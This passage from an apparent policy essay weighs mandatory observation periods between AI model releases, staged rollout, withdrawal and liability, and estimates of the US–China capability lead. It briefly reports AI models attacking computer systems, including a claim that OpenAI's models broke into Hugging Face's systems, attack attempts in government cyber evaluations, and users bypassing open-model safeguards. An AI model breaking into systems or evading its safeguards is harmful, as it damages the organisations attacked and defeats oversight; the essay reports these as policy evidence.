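Someone also has to decide when the period ends. Merger law has a useful default: the waiting period expires automatically unless the agencies ask for more information. An AI observation period could also expire by default, with a regulator able to extend it only by giving written reasons that the developer could challenge in court. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections for any power to restrict a model, including mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. It warns that a president could otherwise hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. That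 danger is greatest when officials decide case by case and in secret, so a published period that applied to every developer would reduce it.

A minimum observation period should exempt repairs, so that a developer can still reverse a bad update within days. To restore an earlier version, add a filter or close a security hole, the developer should only have to notify the regulator that day or shortly afterwards. An update that also made the model more capable would not qualify. A developer with a much safer new model should be able to apply for early release, but would have to show which serious harm the model reduces, since any company can claim its latest model is safer.

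### Three harms and three periods

Suppose a law requires a developer to watch each model in public use for a fixed period before releasing the next one. The developer notices one harm after a week, another after two months and a third after nine months.

| Observation period | One-week harm | Two-month harm | Nine-month harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Found, with 7 days left | Missed | Missed |
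| 30 days | Found, with 23 days left | Missed | Missed |
| 90 days | Found, with 30 days left after the later discovery | Found, with 30 days left | Missed |

In this example, if the observation period is extended from 14 days to 30, the developer finds no new harm but has longer to repair the first fault. If it is extended to 90 days, the developer finds one more harm and has 30 days to fix it before the next release. If the repair takes 45 days, the next model will have the same fault unless the regulator can extend the period.

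Catching the third harm would take at least 270 days. If every release had to wait that long, a developer that now releases a numbered model every 49 days would go from about 22 releases in three years to four. Few governments would accept that for every model, and the earlier evidence on switching suggests that many users would leave for any developer the rule didn't cover. Keeping some people on an older model for nine months would reveal the same harm without stopping new releases, although the models released in the meantime might share the fault.

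The example also assumes that the public is using the model. If the 14 or 30 days pass before release, when only testers are using it, the one-week harm may also go unnoticed. The 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would reveal the two-month harm only if the developer chose to release the model during the wait.

### Releasing in stages

A government could require developers to release a model to a small share of users first, instead of making everyone wait. Suppose a product has 100 million users and a new model seriously harms 1 in 10,000 of them after two months. If everyone gets the model at once, 10,000 people suffer the harm. If a random 1% get it for the first two months, about 100 people do. A hundred cases should be enough to notice if the developer looks for them and compares the 1% with everyone else.

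This is a far better use of two months than keeping the model inside the company. It still delays the benefits for the other 99% of users, and it doesn't solve the nine-month problem if the developer moves to full release after two. But the developer can keep following the first group after that, which would give it a two-month head start on any slow harm because that group would show signs first.

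### Withdrawing a model later

A regulator could also let developers release when they like and remove a model if it proves harmful. The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 shows how fast this can work, since the model disappeared three days after launch. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a more formal power to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither power helps much with an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

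Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare three ways of controlling a product with uncertain effects: advance authorisation, withdrawal and liability. In their model, people learn about the product from experiments before its release and from experience afterwards, and enough bad news after release leads to withdrawal. Testing for longer reduces the risk of exposing people to a bad product, but delays one that may be good.

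A simplified version of this trade-off shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a model is harmful, *b* the monthly benefit if it is safe and *h* the monthly harm if it isn't. Tests before release would reveal the harm after *w* months. If the developer releases at once, the public discovers it after *L* months and the regulator withdraws the model. Testing first costs (1 − *p*)*bw* in lost benefits and saves *phL* in harm, so it is better if

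*phL* > (1 − *p*)*bw*.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is harmful, and that its monthly harm would be five times the monthly benefit of a safe model. Testing before release is then worthwhile if it takes less than about 56% of the time the public would take to notice the harm. That allows about 17 days of testing for a harm the public would notice after one month, and five months for a harm it would notice after nine.

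Slow harms therefore justify longer tests, but only if the tests work faster than ordinary use. If a harm appears only after nine months of use, there may be no quicker way to test for it, in which case *w* equals *L*. In this example, waiting is then worthwhile only if the monthly harm is more than nine times the benefit. A government could reasonably insist on a long wait for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and rely more on monitoring and withdrawal for one that might make some people lonelier. The argument for waiting is stronger when the damage is permanent, because the inequality leaves out harm that continues after withdrawal.

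### Making developers pay

Liability has an advantage over any fixed observation period because it continues after the period ends. A company that expects to pay for harm that takes nine months to appear has a reason to keep looking for it in the tenth month.

Liability gives a developer an incentive to prevent harm only to the extent that it expects to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and its developer has $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to lose at most $100 million, because it can't pay more than it has. If courts can trace only one such harm in five to the right model, the developer's expected loss falls to $20 million. Long detection lags and frequent model changes make slow harms hard to notice and hard to prove in court.

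Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this problem for algorithms whose effects on society are very uncertain. They find that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone produces the best outcome. When tests are cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. Roughly, testing catches some of the disasters a company could never pay for, and liability gives the company a reason to avoid the remaining risks.

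This is a stronger argument for adding liability to an observation period than for making the period long. The finding applies better to cheap tests, such as quick checks before release, than to months of waiting. An observation period can also make liability work better. If the law required developers to record which model each person had used and to keep a comparison group, an injured user would have far better evidence than the families now suing AI companies have.

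Amodei wants both legislation and liability. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability." Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough because companies' incentives don't match the public's. If a company could escape liability by waiting 90 days, it would have little reason to care what happened afterward.

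### Delayed benefits, large firms and box-ticking

A minimum observation period would make people wait longer for better models, including ones that help doctors or find security flaws. How much longer depends heavily on the type of rule. With 90 days between releases instead of 49, the newest public model would be about three weeks older on average than it is now. That seems a modest delay in exchange for nearly twice as much public use of each model. Holding every finished model for 90 days would cause about four times as much delay. A regulator could also let hospitals or security teams use a model early through a limited release, as the American framework does for operators of critical infrastructure.

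A minimum observation period could favor large companies over small ones. Suppose a study of 30,000 long-term users costs $6 million. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year and 12% for one that earns $50 million. Unlike Google, a start-up with a single product also has nothing else to sell while it waits. Amodei would address this by covering only companies near the frontier, which would protect most start-ups.

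However, exempting small companies also brings back the displacement problem, because users could move to an exempt company that is less careful. A threshold based on the number of users would limit this, since a small company would have to follow the rule once it grew large enough. Regulators could also let small developers share a study or pay less for it. Foreign developers that sell to the public in the same country would have to meet the same rule, though it is harder to enforce for models people can download.

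The objection that companies would treat the period as a formality is harder to answer. Once a law names a number of days, reaching that number tends to become the goal. A developer could let 90 days go by, learn nothing and release the next model on day 91. Regulators can fall into the same habit, as the rush of drug approvals just before the FDA's deadlines suggests.

The law could instead require evidence of monitoring in addition to a minimum number of days. Before its next general release, a developer might have to show an auditor how many people had used the current model for three months, how it had checked on them and how many serious cases its monitoring was likely to miss. A company with few long-term users would have to wait longer or recruit more. A company that had found no harm because it hadn't looked would fail the audit, no matter how long it had waited.

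## Would waiting hand the lead to other countries?

A law that made American developers wait would apply to Chinese developers only where they sold to Americans. If Chinese developers continued at full speed elsewhere, they might overtake the American companies, and the most capable models would then come from developers with no duty to wait. Amodei accepts this limit. He wrote in September that pacing in democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that slowing by more than that would let Chinese projects pull ahead (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months and warns that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

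The lead limits the total delay, but a rule can stay in force for longer than the lead because American developers keep advancing under it. If the best American models are *L* months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and a rule slows American developers to *k* times the Chinese pace, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *k*) months. With a seven-month lead, that takes 14 months if American developers move at half the Chinese pace and 28 months if they move at three-quarters of it. If *k* is 1 or more, China never catches up.

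### How far behind the other models are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index of capability. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). The evaluators find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and can then check when American models reached the same ability.

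DeepSeek's own figures imply a gap of only about two months. They differ from CAISI's estimate largely because of the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had never published, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI's estimate is more believable, even though CAISI works for a government that wants to stay ahead of China. It committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and developers can't prepare for a test they have never seen.

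Other estimates give the American lead over China as a percentage. The 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. By October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are a poor measure of the lead in time, even though they make the countries look almost level. When the best models score above 90% on a test, even a model from the previous year may be only a few points behind.

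Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking ability and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from February on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched a model from the previous November.

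The gap looks even wider on the hardest tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared another Chinese model with the strongest American ones. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models. When asked to turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 attempts, while the American models did in about half.

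Even people who use the same scores can disagree about how many months Chinese models trail American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that a Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. Comparing it with the next weaker American model overstates the gap, while using the next stronger one understates it. When developers release models every seven weeks, that choice can change the estimate by seven weeks. The blogger prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models, which is roughly what CAISI does.

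A reasonable range for the American lead is four to nine months. The upper end comes from late November, when *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's output) could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### What a wait would use up

A four-month lead is longer than the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal, but even a nine-month lead is only about half of the 17 months in the GPT-4o example. If developers had to stop their research to watch for slow harms, they could lose the lead before they found anything.

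Developers can keep training while they delay a general release. The table assumes that American developers start 210 days ahead, both in research and in the models they sell, and that the two countries would otherwise advance at the same pace.

| What the rule delays | Lead in research | Lead in public models |
|---|---|---|
| One general release, by 90 days | 210 days | 120 days during the delay, then 210 again |
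| Every general release, because developers hold each finished model for 90 days | 210 days | 120 days |
| The development of one generation, by 90 days | 120 days | 120 days |
| The development of three generations in a row, by 90 days each | 60 days behind | 60 days behind |

Holding every release for 90 days shortens the public lead by 90 days in total, however many releases there are, because the holds overlap. A rule would keep shrinking the lead only if it slowed the development of each generation.

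Waiting to release its Mythos-class models halved Anthropic's head start in the market but took away little or none of its head start in research. When China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws in October, Anthropic had had such models for about eight months, but the public had been able to buy one for only about four. This comparison covers one skill and relies on Anthropic's own judgement, but it shows that the two leads can differ by months.

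Delaying a general release might even protect the research lead slightly, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. American businesses and government agencies would get new tools later, though, and the developer might lose customers. Some might go to other American companies, but a switch from Anthropic to OpenAI, for example, wouldn't give China the lead.

Amodei's waiting period does affect research, because it stops a company from using its newest model to build better ones. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A two-month delay fits within every recent estimate of the lead except DeepSeek's own, but a five-month delay would exceed a four-month lead. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay the two milestones by about two and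 four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue. These delays are the middle values of very wide ranges, from a model of events that nobody has yet seen.

The lead might also last longer than its current size in months would imply. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could then work at 53% of full speed without losing ground. Parrack adds that a steadier pace may lose very little time, because accidents, forced pauses and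 a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

If American research were moving 1.9 times as fast, though, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind, and recent estimates don't show that. Chinese developers may be making up the difference by learning from American models and published research. If so, slower American progress would slow them too. Parrack also warns that the lead means little if China can steal a model's weights, and gives having time to improve security as a reason to slow down.

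### Models that nobody can withdraw

No government can recall the open models that people have already downloaded. So users who want something better than their usual developer's current model will have an alternative, whatever the law requires of new releases.

The longer a developer waits, the more attractive that alternative becomes. If open models take about four months to match the best closed model, a leading developer that releases a new model every 90 days always has something better to sell. One that waits nine months would spend the last five selling a model no better than one its customers can download. The open model may also be cheaper to run. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek V4 cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

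Users who switch to an open model such as Kimi K3 may have less protection. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the British and American tests. The Decoder notes that users can easily bypass the safeguards on open models because nobody controls access to the models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the voluntary American framework for testing models before release reportedly doesn't cover open models. However, the same article says that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

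A downloaded open model stays the same for as long as someone keeps it, so a researcher could study the same version for years. But no company sees the conversations people have with it, so slow harm may take longer to notice.

### China's rules before launch

Chinese developers also have to wait before they can offer a chatbot to the public. Under measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

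A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks to check, including political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights. The developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The standard also calls for attention to deception, self-replication and biological weapons, but includes no test for them.

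A computer could put those questions to a model in an hour. The process takes far longer because officials also ask their own questions and may make the developer try again. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee at a Hangzhou company who said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process had taken months. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. Those 168 days are only a loose guide to how long the review takes, because the rules were in force for just the last 16 and Baidu was still improving the product.

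So Chinese companies can't launch whatever they like as soon as it is ready, and in this respect Chinese law is stricter than American law. But the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company's own research, and they haven't stopped Chinese developers from publishing model weights for the rest of the world to download. They therefore do little to slow China's progress at the frontier.

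The assessment also examines a model's answers, not its effects on people who use it for months. Draft rules that the regulator published in December 2025 address those effects more directly. They would require providers of humanlike companion chatbots to look for signs of emotional dependence and remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A provider would also need a security assessment once it had a million registered users.

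### Slow down, stop or keep going

Amodei wants American developers to slow down by less than their lead while the United States keeps its export controls on advanced chips, which help preserve that lead. In his November essay, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Anthropic would benefit commercially from controls that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its advice calls for some caution.

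In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of four to nine months is too short to provide that. To get the extra time, he needs either controls that widen the lead considerably or an agreement with China, the last of the three steps in his plan.

Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks many years of slower development are necessary, far more than the American lead allows. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

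That fallback is close to Amodei's plan, so the two disagree mainly about what to try first. Pausing first could make an American offer more believable, since China would have little reason to trust a country that was still racing. But six months of failed talks would use up most of a seven-month lead and leave the United States less able to bargain or slow down afterwards.

President Trump rejects both approaches. Two days after Amodei's September essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Sacks warns that adversaries will catch up if America slows, yet he has dared the companies to slow down on their own. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wants product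 liability to discipline developers, not a system of official approval.

If slowing down helps China, it does so whether a company or Congress made the decision. Sacks could reply that a company can speed up again within days, while a law may take years to repeal. That is a good reason to let a regulator shorten or suspend a waiting period, but not to reject every wait. A 90-day delay to general release would fit within the six-to-nine-month lead he estimates, even if the delay also held up research once.

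### What the two governments have agreed

When President Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They will also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI.

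Those statements don't limit what a developer may train, use or release. Like domestic incident reports, the hotline could help governments notice sudden accidents sooner, but it would help less with slow harms. Even for sudden accidents, a government that saw a model attack other computers would have to tell the other side quickly. Governments also couldn't use the hotline to verify a freeze, because it carries only what each one chooses to report.

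Inspectors would need access to data centres or companies to verify a limit on training. A limit on how often developers release new models publicly would be much easier to check. It would also give people in both countries more time with each model, but it wouldn't slow the automated research that most worries Amodei and Lifland.
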